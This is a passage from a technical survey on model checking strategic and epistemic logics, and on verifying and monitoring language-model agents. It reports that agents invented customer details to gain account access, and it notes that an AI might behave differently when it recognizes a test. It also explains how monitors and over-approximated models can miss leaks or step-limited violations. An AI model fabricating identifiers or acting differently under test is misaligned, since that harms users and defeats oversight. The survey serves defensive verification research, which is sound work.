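The controller has two actions, so it needs one bit per observation. With two trains, seven of its eight conceivable observations can actually occur.

With three trains, the one-at-a-time method took about 0.05 seconds to check each of the controller's strategies. At that rate, checking them all with four trains would take about 40 days. Checking all strategies at once was much faster, but its run time was hard to predict. With four trains, it took 3 hours and 41 minutes for the controller's strategies, which are encoded in 26 bits. That was about 16 times as long as for the trains' strategies, which are encoded in 48 bits.

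The controller's strategy for two trains admits a train when the tunnel is recorded as Empty and both trains are requesting entry, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also admits one when the tunnel is recorded as Full and exactly one train is requesting entry. This is safe as long as the trains follow their rule, because a train stays inside for only one round, so the first train leaves as the second enters.

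Every temporal operator in these formulas has its own A, so the formulas belong to ESL⁻, the CTL-based fragment. Model checking for ESL⁻ is PSPACE-complete when the input lists every state. But according to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026), the input languages of MCK, MCMAS and NuSMV correspond naturally to compact descriptions, for which the worst case can be much harder.

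None of the evaluations described here covers full epistemic strategy logic. Adding an operator to the BDD algorithm would not be enough to handle it. The algorithm records only which states and strategies make each subformula true, but in the full logic the truth of a subformula containing x can also depend on the rest of the run.

### Abilities that exist only on paper

A tool that does not require uniform strategies can report an ability that an agent does not have. Lomuscio and Raimondi demonstrate this with a card game in *MCMAS*. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. The dealer gives the player one card, takes one and leaves the third face down on the table. The player sees only their own card and can keep it or swap it for the one on the table.

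| Player's card | Dealer's card | Keep | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ace | king | wins | loses |
| ace | queen | loses | wins |
| king | queen | wins | loses |
| king | ace | loses | wins |
| queen | ace | wins | loses |
| queen | king | loses | wins |

In every deal, one of the two actions wins. MCMAS therefore evaluates the ATL formula ⟨⟨player⟩⟩ F win as true, because its ordinary ATL operator lets the player choose as if the dealer's card were visible. But a deterministic uniform strategy must fix one action for each card the player might hold. There are only eight such strategies, and each wins in exactly three of the six deals. MCMAS also has an operator restricted to strategies that the player can carry out without guessing, and with it MCMAS correctly finds that the player cannot guarantee a win.

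For a formula with a single strategy operator, a tool that ignores uniformity can report a strategy that does not exist, but it cannot miss one that does. An agent that cannot reach its goal even when it sees everything cannot reach it with less information either. The error may cause a false alarm if the agent is an attacker. It is much more dangerous if the agent is a safety controller, because the tool may approve a design that does not work.

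Checking ATL with perfect information takes only polynomial time on an explicit model, which makes it tempting to ignore uniformity. Huang and van der Meyden noted in 2014 that the 2009 release of MCMAS ignored it when checking ATEL. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski write in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) that MCMAS included some early attempts at handling imperfect information, but that this was never the tool's main purpose.

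### Exact answers for uniform strategies

MCMAS-SLK, an extension of MCMAS, gives exact answers for memoryless uniform strategies. Like MCK, it uses BDDs to store sets of states paired with strategies. Čermák and colleagues tested it on the dining cryptographers, a protocol for anonymous announcements. Several cryptographers want to know whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning who. Each flips a coin that only they and one neighbour can see, and announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different. Whoever paid announces the opposite. Since two people see each coin, an odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid.

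The program had to confirm that, in this case, a cryptographer who didn't pay knows that one of the others paid but not which one. The test used two versions of the formula, one that covers only time and knowledge and one that also quantifies over every agent's strategy.

| Cryptographers | Reachable states | Time and knowledge | With strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,056 | 0.30 s | 2.11 s |
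| 12 | 212,992 | 0.02 s | 11.78 s |
| 14 | 983,040 | 0.09 s | 85.29 s |
| 17 | 9.44 million | 0.13 s | 768.34 s |

These times exclude finding the reachable states, which took less than ten seconds in all four cases. Checking knowledge has become much faster since an early version of MCMAS took eight hours for eight cryptographers on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. But with 17 cryptographers, quantifying over strategies made the check almost 6,000 times slower.

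MCMAS-SLK failed on a much smaller system, the cake-cutting game with two agents and a cake of size three, which has only 29 reachable states. The encoding needed 105 Boolean variables, most of them for strategies, and the diagrams grew to about a billion nodes. With a cake of size two, the tool constructed a fair procedure.

*Practical verification of multi-agent systems against Slk specifications* (Cermak, Lomuscio and Mogavero, 2017) later reported further benchmarks for the tool. Imperial College London's *Extensions for MCMAS* still describes the tool as experimental.

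### Three exact methods on the same problems

Huang and van der Meyden's method is not always the fastest. Busard, Pecheur and colleagues, in *Comparing Approaches for Model Checking Strategies under Imperfect Information and Fairness Constraints*, implemented three exact methods for memoryless uniform strategies in the same Python framework:

- The *partial* method tries one strategy at a time and fixes the agents' choices only in situations that the strategy can lead to.
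- The *early* method builds a strategy step by step and stops as soon as all ways of completing it win or all of them lose.
- The *symbolic* method treats all strategies at once, as Huang and van der Meyden do.

All three methods support *fairness conditions*, which exclude runs where some event stops happening. Excluding these runs can change the answer. For example, if the dealer in the card game deals repeatedly and each pair of cards keeps coming up, the player will eventually win, even by always keeping the first card.

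The tests used three models, with a time limit of 30 minutes per check. In the first, a general, Tian Ji, races horses against a king without seeing which horses the king has left. In the second, a castle game, workers attack other castles and defend their own. In the third, prisoners can communicate only by switching a light in a room on or off, and they go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room.

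| Model | Number of strategies | Largest case solved |
|---|---|---|
| horse races | 24 with three horses, 20,736 with four | 6 horses |
| castles | 82,944 for each worker | 9 workers |
| prisoners | 20,736 with two prisoners, 11.9 million with three | 3 prisoners |

No method was best on all three models. With six horses, Tian Ji has about 10²⁸ strategies, but the partial method confirmed in about 100 seconds that Tian Ji can eventually win a game. Every strategy eventually wins because the king eventually uses every order of horses, so the method could stop after checking the first strategy. The symbolic method had to process all the strategies and could handle at most four horses for this question.

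The partial method did badly when few or no strategies won. In the smallest castle game, it had to show that two workers could not destroy all three castles. The workers have 6.9 billion joint strategies, and the method ran out of time. The symbolic method solved this case because its diagrams stayed small.

Busard and colleagues also tried discarding, before the main search, every action that loses even for an agent who sees everything. In the larger castle games, this step was enough to prove that the two workers had no winning strategy. But when a formula had one strategy operator inside another, the program then had to evaluate the inner formula in every reachable state. The partial method could handle four horses only without this step.

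The order of the BDD variables also affects the run time. NuSMV, the model checker the tool is built on, can change the order during a check, and in one test the order it found while discarding losing actions was much better than the initial one. In a test of 18 heuristics for choosing a new order, the run time stayed at around 120 seconds whichever one was used. Busard and colleagues write that the initial order strongly influences the orders found later, but they did not measure its effect.

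They advise running all the methods in parallel, since it is often unclear in advance whether many strategies win. They also left knowledge operators out of the test formulas, because evaluating observational knowledge takes negligible time compared with searching for strategies.

### Agents that see and remember everything

MCMAS-SL[1G] gives exact answers for One-Goal Strategy Logic when agents see the entire state and remember all of its history. These agents can tell all states apart, so uniformity doesn't restrict their strategies. The tool translates the temporal goal into an automaton, combines it with the system to form a two-player game, and solves the game.

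*Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications* (Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, 2015) constructs a scheduler from a specification in this logic. The scheduler shares a resource among several processes so that no process waits forever.

| Processes | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.12 s |
| 3 | 21 | 6.39 s |
| 4 | 49 | 338.16 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6,131.43 s |
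| 6 | 257 | 85,976.57 s |

The last case took almost 24 hours for only 257 states. Each additional process adds a condition to the formula, and the algorithm's worst-case time is doubly exponential in the formula's length but polynomial in the model's size. When the formula stayed the same size, the tool could handle about 100,000 states efficiently.

The runs in the table used an optimization that translates each condition into a separate automaton. Without it, checking five processes took more than eight hours, and checking six exceeded the available memory.

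### Upper and lower bounds

A program can try to find out whether a uniform strategy exists by checking two easier formulas instead of searching for the strategy. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski describe this method for ATL. The *upper bound* is true if the agents could succeed if they saw everything. If it is false, they can't succeed with less information either. The *lower bound* is a stricter condition that is true only if a uniform strategy exists. The result is correct when both bounds are true or both are false, and the check is inconclusive otherwise.

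In the card game, the upper bound is true because the player could win every deal if the dealer's card were visible. The lower bound must be false because no uniform strategy guarantees a win. The method therefore gives no answer, even though checking the eight strategies exactly would be trivial.

Finding a good lower bound is difficult. The obvious approach is to work backwards from the goal, as for CTL, repeatedly adding states from which the agents have an action that certainly leads into the set found so far. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested this method and found it much faster than exact checking, but the method's answers showed no correlation with the correct ones. The method tests for a different kind of ability, in which agents can work out a new strategy as they go along.

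Jamroga and colleagues prove that, for a single agent, the computation gives a valid lower bound if it starts from the states in which the agent *knows* that it has reached the goal, instead of from all goal states. This isn't enough for groups, so they also change the single-step operator to cover all the states that the group might confuse with the current one.

*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) used such bounds in its experiments, and they always matched. This is encouraging, but the card game shows that they may not match on other problems. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) also aims to reduce the computation needed, by allowing a third truth value in a simplified model.

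Ferrando and Malvone's procedure approximates ATL\* checking for agents with perfect recall and imperfect information. It is in the same complexity class as exact checking for agents with perfect recall and perfect information.

### Making the model smaller

STV, a tool for memoryless uniform strategies, stores each state separately instead of using BDDs. It can compute upper and lower bounds or search for a strategy directly, discarding partial strategies that are no better than others. It was built for questions such as whether voters can verify their votes, or whether somebody can force them to vote a certain way.

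*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) added two ways of working with smaller models. The first, *partial-order reduction*, is automatic. If agents act one at a time and their steps don't affect each other, the order of the steps often makes no difference to the property being checked. Ten agents who each take one independent step can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 different states. If the order doesn't matter, the program can explore just one, with 11 states.

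In the second method, the user designs a smaller model by hand and specifies which states of the two models correspond. The tool then checks in polynomial time whether this correspondence preserves the agents' abilities. Constructing such a model automatically is at least as hard as the original verification problem.

Kurpiewski and colleagues give no run times for the new version. They report that in recent case studies on voting, only toy models could be verified because larger models had too many states. *STV+AGR* (2022) adds a method that checks parts of a system separately, using simplified assumptions about how the other parts behave.

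### Letting a language model propose strategies

VITAMIN is a framework for combining different logics, models and checking methods. *VITAMIN* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) criticizes MCMAS and STV as hard to extend, and hard to use without a background in formal methods. In VITAMIN's browser interface, the user enters the agents, states and actions one after another. The module determines whether answers are exact and whether strategies have to be uniform. The paper presents no benchmarks. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) describes VITAMIN as a prototype and reports that it supports 12 logics.

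*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) combines VITAMIN with the language model Qwen3-32B to look for *natural strategies*, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if you are waiting and the light is green, enter". A limit k restricts the total size of the rules' conditions. Exhaustive methods generate every strategy within the limit, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with k.

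The language model reads the system and the goal and proposes a strategy. VITAMIN then checks whether the strategy is valid, stays within the limit and achieves the goal. If the strategy fails, the language model can receive an explanation and try again. The search may be unreliable, but a strategy that VITAMIN accepts works in the model of the system.

If the language model finds no natural strategy, one may still exist, so the program also runs an ordinary ATL check without the limit k. If this check shows that no strategy exists, then no natural strategy exists either. If it shows that a strategy exists but the language model has found none, it remains open whether a natural strategy exists.

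Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The program proposed a wrong strategy in 41 cases and missed a possible one in 72, for an accuracy of 92%. This accuracy includes problems for which the program correctly proposed nothing, so it doesn't measure the share of existing strategies the program found. It also excludes 51 cases with unreadable output.

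| Tool | States | Agents in the group | Limit k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV, exhaustive | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV, exhaustive | 10 | 3 | 8 | 95.7 s |
| NatSTV, exhaustive | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 s |
| NatSTV, exhaustive | 14 | 3 | 10 | no result |
| language model with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| language model with VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| language model with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
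| language model with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

The language model was slower on the smallest systems but could handle much larger ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the limits and group sizes differ, and an exhaustive search can also prove that no strategy within the limit exists. The models of the systems don't specify what each agent observes. A rule can refer to any fact that labels a state, so an accepted strategy may depend on information a real agent would not have.

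The tools thus answer different questions:

| Tool or method | Kind of answer | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| MCK with strategy bits | exact | memoryless, uniform |
| MCMAS, ordinary ATL operator | exact for agents who see everything | need not be uniform |
| MCMAS-SLK | exact | memoryless, uniform |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | exact | perfect information and perfect recall |
| partial, early and symbolic methods | exact | memoryless, uniform |
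| STV | bounds, or a search for a strategy | memoryless, uniform |
| VITAMIN | depends on the module | depend on the module |
| language model with VITAMIN | accepted strategies are certain to work in the model | memoryless; observations not modelled |

### LTL in industry

Engineers use LTL in industry even though model checking for it is PSPACE-complete. Bell Labs used the LTL model checker SPIN on the call-processing software of a telephone switch, and in 2005 the IEEE standardized PSL, an LTL-based language for specifying circuits. LTL's use in industry does not show that the PSPACE fragments of epistemic strategy logic are equally practical.

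The difficulty of verifying LTL comes from the formula, which engineers can usually keep short. Verifying strategies can be difficult even with a short formula, because the number of strategies can grow quickly with the size of the model. In the tunnel example, the formula for the controller's task stays short and essentially the same as trains are added, but the number of strategies rises from 128 with two trains to 67 million with four.

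### Petri nets

Even an EXPSPACE-complete problem can have useful solvers. A *Petri net* consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The *coverability problem* asks whether a net can reach a situation with at least a given number of tokens in certain places. Lipton proved in 1976 that solving this problem requires exponential space in the worst case, and Rackoff proved in 1978 that exponential space is enough.

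Petri nets can model programs with any number of threads. Suppose that each thread is a token in the place "idle" or "critical", and that a third place, "lock", starts with one token. To enter the critical section, a thread moves from "idle" to "critical" and removes the token from "lock". When it leaves, it puts the token back. The tokens in "critical" and "lock" always add up to one, so two threads can never be in the critical section together, however many threads there are.

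Solvers look for such equations automatically. In 2014, Esparza and colleagues presented Petrinizer, which quickly proves most of the safe instances in a large benchmark collection, although its method can't settle every instance. QCover, which Blondin and colleagues presented in 2016, solved more of 176 benchmark instances than any earlier tool. Worst-case nets are very different. Those in Lipton's proof can count to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, while their size grows only in proportion to n. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits.

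Epistemic strategy logic might also be easier in practice than its worst case suggests. The Turing machine proof uses strategies to store the addresses of tape cells, which engineers would not normally want to specify. Jamroga and Knapik point out that many hard problems have relatively few difficult instances and are fairly easy otherwise.

But the success with Petri nets may not carry over to strategies, for two reasons. First, the Petri net methods that need little computation often prove the property engineers want, that a program can't reach an error. For strategies, the approximation that needs the least computation assumes perfect information, so it can prove that an attacker will fail but not that a controller with limited information will succeed. Second, many of the Petri net benchmarks come from real programs, and the programmers usually had a simple reason to believe their code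 was correct. Busard and colleagues, by contrast, call their own examples toy models and suggest testing their methods on real cases. The cake-cutting game with 29 states shows that even a tiny system can be too hard for a tool, but not how often this would happen with systems people actually build.

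## Checking language-model agents before deployment

An agent built on a language model doesn't follow rules that a modeller can write down, unlike the trains, card players and prisoners in the published experiments. The language model reads a text and proposes an action, such as sending an email or querying a database. An ordinary program, the *framework*, carries out the action with a software tool and adds the result to the text. To check such an agent before deployment, a model checker needs a finite model of the agent and its surroundings, and a formula that expresses the requirement. The engineer also needs a reason to believe that the finite model fits the real system.

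A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent built on one has bounded memory if its storage is also limited, and checking ATL properties is then decidable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) instead considers imperfect information with perfect recall the realistic case for language-model agents, and in that case the problem is undecidable. For an agent with bounded memory, the main obstacle is size. If the model reads 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts has half a million digits, so a checker can only use a far simpler model of the agent.

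### Simplified models of agents

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for language-model agents. Only two of the studies verify multi-agent systems. Both reduce the system to a single state machine, and neither uses ATL or any other strategic logic. One of the two checks whether a language model has divided tasks among robots without causing collisions or breaking the required order.

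The other is *AgentVerify* (2026), which treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine. The framework reports events such as a database write, and a hand-made table maps each event to one of about 120 states. Where the language model has a choice, the machine has several possible next states. Engineers can fill in 23 LTL templates, one of which forbids the agent to delete something and send an email afterwards:

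G ¬(delete ∧ F email).

The experiments checked recorded runs from 15 synthetic scenarios, not all runs of this machine. Accuracy was 86.67%, compared with 80% for a simpler method that checks each action on its own. The difference is one scenario and is not statistically significant, so the experiments provide little evidence about model checking before deployment.

Some of the templates also depend on facts that no event log contains. One requires that the agent never answer a person deceptively. A model checker can treat "this answer is deceptive" as a basic fact, but a person or another system has to decide which answers are deceptive.

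If engineers fix an agent's workflow in advance, a program can extract a model of it from the code. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool, AgentProof, that does this for four common frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule about human approval. The tool checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. But most deployed agents decide their next steps as they go, so there is no complete workflow to extract.

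Other researchers model only the part of the system where they expect a particular fault. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that share stored data. Suppose an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a flight request. If the user changes the date to 21 June during those seconds, the agent books the old date, although no component has failed. Khan formalized four such faults and used a model checker to find an example of each in systems with two agents and at most four operations. Khan also wrote detectors, with machine-checked proofs that they report these faults and nothing else. The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, which is usually false in deployed systems.

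### Strategies that exist and strategies that agents use

Even if the strategic-logic formula ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ p is true, a language-model agent may not find the winning strategy or may not follow it.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested language-model agents in an auction whose rules make it optimal for every bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Agents based on one language model did so in all 30 trials, while agents based on another did so in only 3.3% of trials, although their bids were usually close. They also note that MCP and A2A, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, don't guarantee anything about the outcome of a negotiation. They propose a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. In their experiments, this program reduced the variation in outcomes for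 both language models.

For these agents, a negative answer from a strategy checker is therefore more useful than a positive one. If no strategy lets an agent reach a confidential file, the language model cannot find one, however capable it is, as long as the checker's model includes every action the agent can take. A positive answer becomes useful if an engineer installs the winning strategy as ordinary code, for example in a controller that supervises the agent.

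### Translating requirements into formulas

Most people state their requirements in ordinary language. Language models can translate these into formal languages, but a translation can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues report results for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Even if errors are rare, though, a checker given the wrong formula can approve an unsafe system without any sign of a problem.

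Adding a formal check can reduce accuracy, as an experiment with GPT-5 shows. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 translated plans and their goals into a model and a formula, which the model checker NuSMV used to decide whether each plan was valid. This gave the right answer in 95.9% of cases, excluding the 6.9% in which NuSMV could not process the translation. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right in 99.6% of cases. Some plans passed the formal check even though the translation did not fully reflect them. A person can inspect the model and the formula, which is an advantage of the formal method, but the experiment did not test whether people would find the translation errors.

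Strategic requirements add the question of who is able to do what. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, built a dataset of 1,100 English requirements with their translations into ATL or ATL\*. One example states that a drone can ensure its eventual return to base, and adds that "the rover can too". The correct translation has two separate abilities:

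⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F (drone at base) ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ F (rover at base).

A translator might instead write ⟨⟨Drone, Rover⟩⟩, which treats the two as a team. This requirement is weaker because each machine may then rely on the other's help.

After training on such examples, the best small open model translated 84% of the test sentences correctly. The best commercial model, which was given only a few examples, reached 86%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another language model graded the translations. Aruta and colleagues chose the grader that agreed best with human experts, because the strongest commercial models rejected too many correct translations.

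Users of the model checker VITAMIN can now enter strategic requirements in plain English, which a translator converts into ATL. But the definition of ATL used for the translation assumes that agents see the entire state and remember everything. A user who writes "the agent can guarantee" may therefore get an answer about an agent with far more information than the real one. ATL also has no knowledge operators, so the translator cannot express requirements about what an attacker must not learn.

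### When a cautious model hides a leak

Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do, so engineers often check a model of the agent that can do more than the real agent. This *over-approximation* contains every real run and some that never happen. It is safe to use for a requirement such as "the agent never makes a payment without approval". If no run of the over-approximation breaks the rule, no real run does, so the extra runs can only cause false alarms.

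For secrets, the same precaution can produce a false approval. Suppose an agent answers a manager's mail and can read confidential files. A journalist invites the manager to an interview and sees only the reply. The agent declines if the company is planning a merger and accepts otherwise. The checker's model allows either reply in either situation. Compare two of its runs:

| Run | Merger planned | Reply | Where the run can happen |
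|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | declines | real system and checker's model |
| 2 | no | declines | checker's model only |

The requirement is that the journalist J never learns of the merger:

G ¬K_J merger.

In the real system, the agent declines only if there is a merger, so the journalist learns of it when the reply arrives in run 1. In the checker's model, run 2 looks the same to the journalist but contains no merger, so the journalist does not know. The journalist also does not know if the agent accepts, because the model contains a run with that reply and no merger. The checker therefore reports that the secret is safe, although the agent reveals it whenever it declines.

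The error occurs because a knowledge operator quantifies over all runs that look the same to the agent. Extra runs make it harder for agents to know things, which is harmless if the formula requires knowledge but dangerous if it requires ignorance. For strategic formulas, whether extra actions are harmless or dangerous similarly depends on who receives them.

| Requirement | What the model adds | Possible error |
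|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays without approval | extra behaviour of the agent | false alarm |
| The operator always finds out about a fault | extra behaviour of the agent | false alarm |
| A controller can stop the agent | extra actions for the agent | false alarm |
| The agent can complete its task | extra actions for the agent | false approval |
| The journalist never learns of the merger | extra behaviour of the agent | false approval |

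Bollig (2026) warns more generally in *Runtime Verification* that a verdict reached before deployment can be misleading, because an abstract model may contain runs that are impossible in reality.

Removing uncertain runs from the model does not solve the problem, because a removed run may be real and leak the secret. A sound check needs a large set that contains every run the system might produce and a small set that contains only runs that can certainly happen. For every moment of every run in the large set, the small set must contain a run that looks the same to the attacker but in which the secret is false. Tests can help fill the small set. For example, run 2 belongs there if the agent has declined an interview in a test without a merger, under conditions that could also arise in practice.

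Epistemic strategy logic offers another solution. The leak resembles the one in the encryption example, where an attacker who knew the encryption agent's strategy could read the secret from the channel. Let A be the agent that answers the mail, and replace the requirement with

G ¬D_{J, σ(A)} merger.

This operator compares only runs in which A follows the same strategy. If the model allows the strategy "decline exactly if there is a merger", the formula is false and the checker finds the leak. The assumption that the journalist knows A's strategy is realistic if A uses a publicly available language model, because the journalist can run a copy and see how it responds.

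The formula is true only if no allowed strategy leaks the secret, so the agent usually fails the check while it can read the merger files. An engineer can fix this by having invitations answered by a separate agent that can neither read those files nor learn their contents from other agents' messages. No uniform strategy for this agent can depend on the merger.

Even this check can miss a leak if the agent acts randomly, as language models often do. Suppose it declines 99% of invitations when there is a merger and 1% when there is none. Both runs in the table can then occur, so the journalist never *knows* that a merger is planned. But if the probability of a merger was 50% before the reply, a refusal raises it to 99%. Detecting such a leak requires a logic that can express probabilities, which epistemic strategy logic cannot.

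### Smaller claims and smaller systems

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by checking less, for example by verifying only the framework. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) allows the language model to produce any output of the permitted type and requires the framework to enforce its rules for every such output.

An agent framework can require a person's approval for each exact payment and cancel that approval once the payment is made. To verify this rule, the checker only needs to track whether a valid approval exists, not why the agent asked for the payment. The result still holds if a developer replaces the language model with a more capable one. It does not guarantee that the payment is sensible, because the agent may have misled the person who approved it, and it does not cover actions that bypass the framework.

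Another option is to check only a limited number of steps. Dantas and colleagues report that existing methods handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The agent in the AgentVerify experiments had 15 tools, which allow 577 billion different sequences of ten calls and about 2 × 10³⁵ sequences of thirty, even without counting the inputs to each tool. This growth makes longer plans difficult to check, even though model checkers do not have to list the sequences one by one.

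A step limit can also cause a verifier to miss serious failures. The version of AgentVerify that monitored agents while they ran checked only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it missed all the catastrophic violations in the benchmark because they took more steps than that to develop.

Checking what an agent produces can be easier than checking the agent. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and Alqasimi, 2026), language-model agents work out what a piece of code is supposed to do and how to divide up the verification. An ordinary model checker then searches for errors up to a fixed bound. When it finds one, the system tries to reproduce the error by running the code, and corrects the specification if the error was not real. Sun and colleagues applied this method to operating-system and compiler code written by language models. A mistaken specification can still hide an error, but the agents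 cannot simply declare the code correct.

### Monitoring agents while they run

A monitor follows the actual run and does not have to consider everything the agent might do later. Bollig describes monitors with three possible verdicts: the requirement is certainly true, certainly false, or still open given the observations so far. For "no payment without approval", the verdict usually stays open while the agent follows the rule and becomes "false" when the agent breaks it. A monitor that checks each payment before the framework carries it out can prevent the violation. For "every request eventually receives an answer", the verdict may stay open forever, because an answer could still come.

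Secrets are harder to monitor, because whether the journalist has learned of the merger depends on what the agent would have replied if there had been no merger. The actual run does not show this, so the monitor needs a model of the other possible runs. If that model includes replies the agent would never give, the monitor can miss the leak, just as a model checker can.

*AgentGuard* (2025) builds its model while the agent is running. It records the agent's inputs and outputs, estimates how likely each next step is, and continually updates a Markov decision process. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the probability of failure. This can give early warnings, but the estimates for rare behaviour are based on few observations.

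Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee that an agent will finish its task safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Before each action, the agent's own language model, given different instructions, checked whether the action followed the company's rules. If it didn't, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

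The checker blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding of any single study in their survey and summarize it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR stands for the rate of safe success. The detailed results do not support that summary:

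| Language model | Tasks | Safe success without checker | Safe success with checker | Any success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

In this experiment, the checker did not make weak agents safe. Their safe success was close to zero without it, and adding it raised safe success slightly or left it unchanged. Agents with the checker were also more expensive to run because they processed two to three times as many tokens.

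The most common violation was inventing customer details. When one customer did not want to give any personal information, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the language-model checker with a simple program that rejects any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session. This rule is easy to state in temporal logic as a requirement that the agent must have received an identifier before using it.

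Blocking an action can work better if the system also finds an alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the language model towards a permitted action as it writes its output. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

These figures come from a young field. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research. Seven claims, including those on PDDL translation and safe task completion, received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different numbers. Two claims were rated "moderate" and none "high". The survey is also limited because only one person selected the studies. When the team later repeated the search, it found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed.

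### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Because testing has limits, some researchers want formal guarantees for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Above a certain level of risk, developers would have to show that their system is safe.

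Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

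One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and for the behaviour of people or markets this may be as hard as building the model.

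Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but a model inside a powerful AI is of little use for a guarantee if people cannot examine it. They acknowledge that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable. They suggest including a range of possible behaviours for each person, and their definition asks for over-approximation wherever feasible. This is reasonable for physical harm, but for secrets it can lead to the same false approval as in the merger example.

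A second objection is that nobody can define harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult for a general chatbot, but point out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what the AI should do. They recommend starting with narrower systems, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Later work gives both sides some support. Dantas and colleagues conclude in 2026 that specification is the main bottleneck and that proofs based on wrong formulas create false confidence. Moon and Varshney show how to state useful guarantees about a framework without defining harm or modeling the whole world. Such guarantees answer the objection for actions that the framework controls, but not for an agent that influences the world mainly through what it tells people.

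### Proofs written by AI

The third objection, that formal verification takes a great deal of expert work, is much weaker than it was. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over most of the work of finding proofs. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks step by step. A program of a few hundred lines can do the checking, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In software verification, Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a tool based on language models, produced correct proofs for 86% of a benchmark. As such proofs become easier to produce, developers could require an agent to supply one with every program it writes, or verify a framework again after each change.

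A better prover does not remove the worst-case limits, since some true instances of EXPSPACE-complete problems have no short proofs. A proof also cannot cover what the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Likewise, an AI could correctly prove that, in the model containing run 2, the journalist never learns of the merger, but the real agent would still reveal it.

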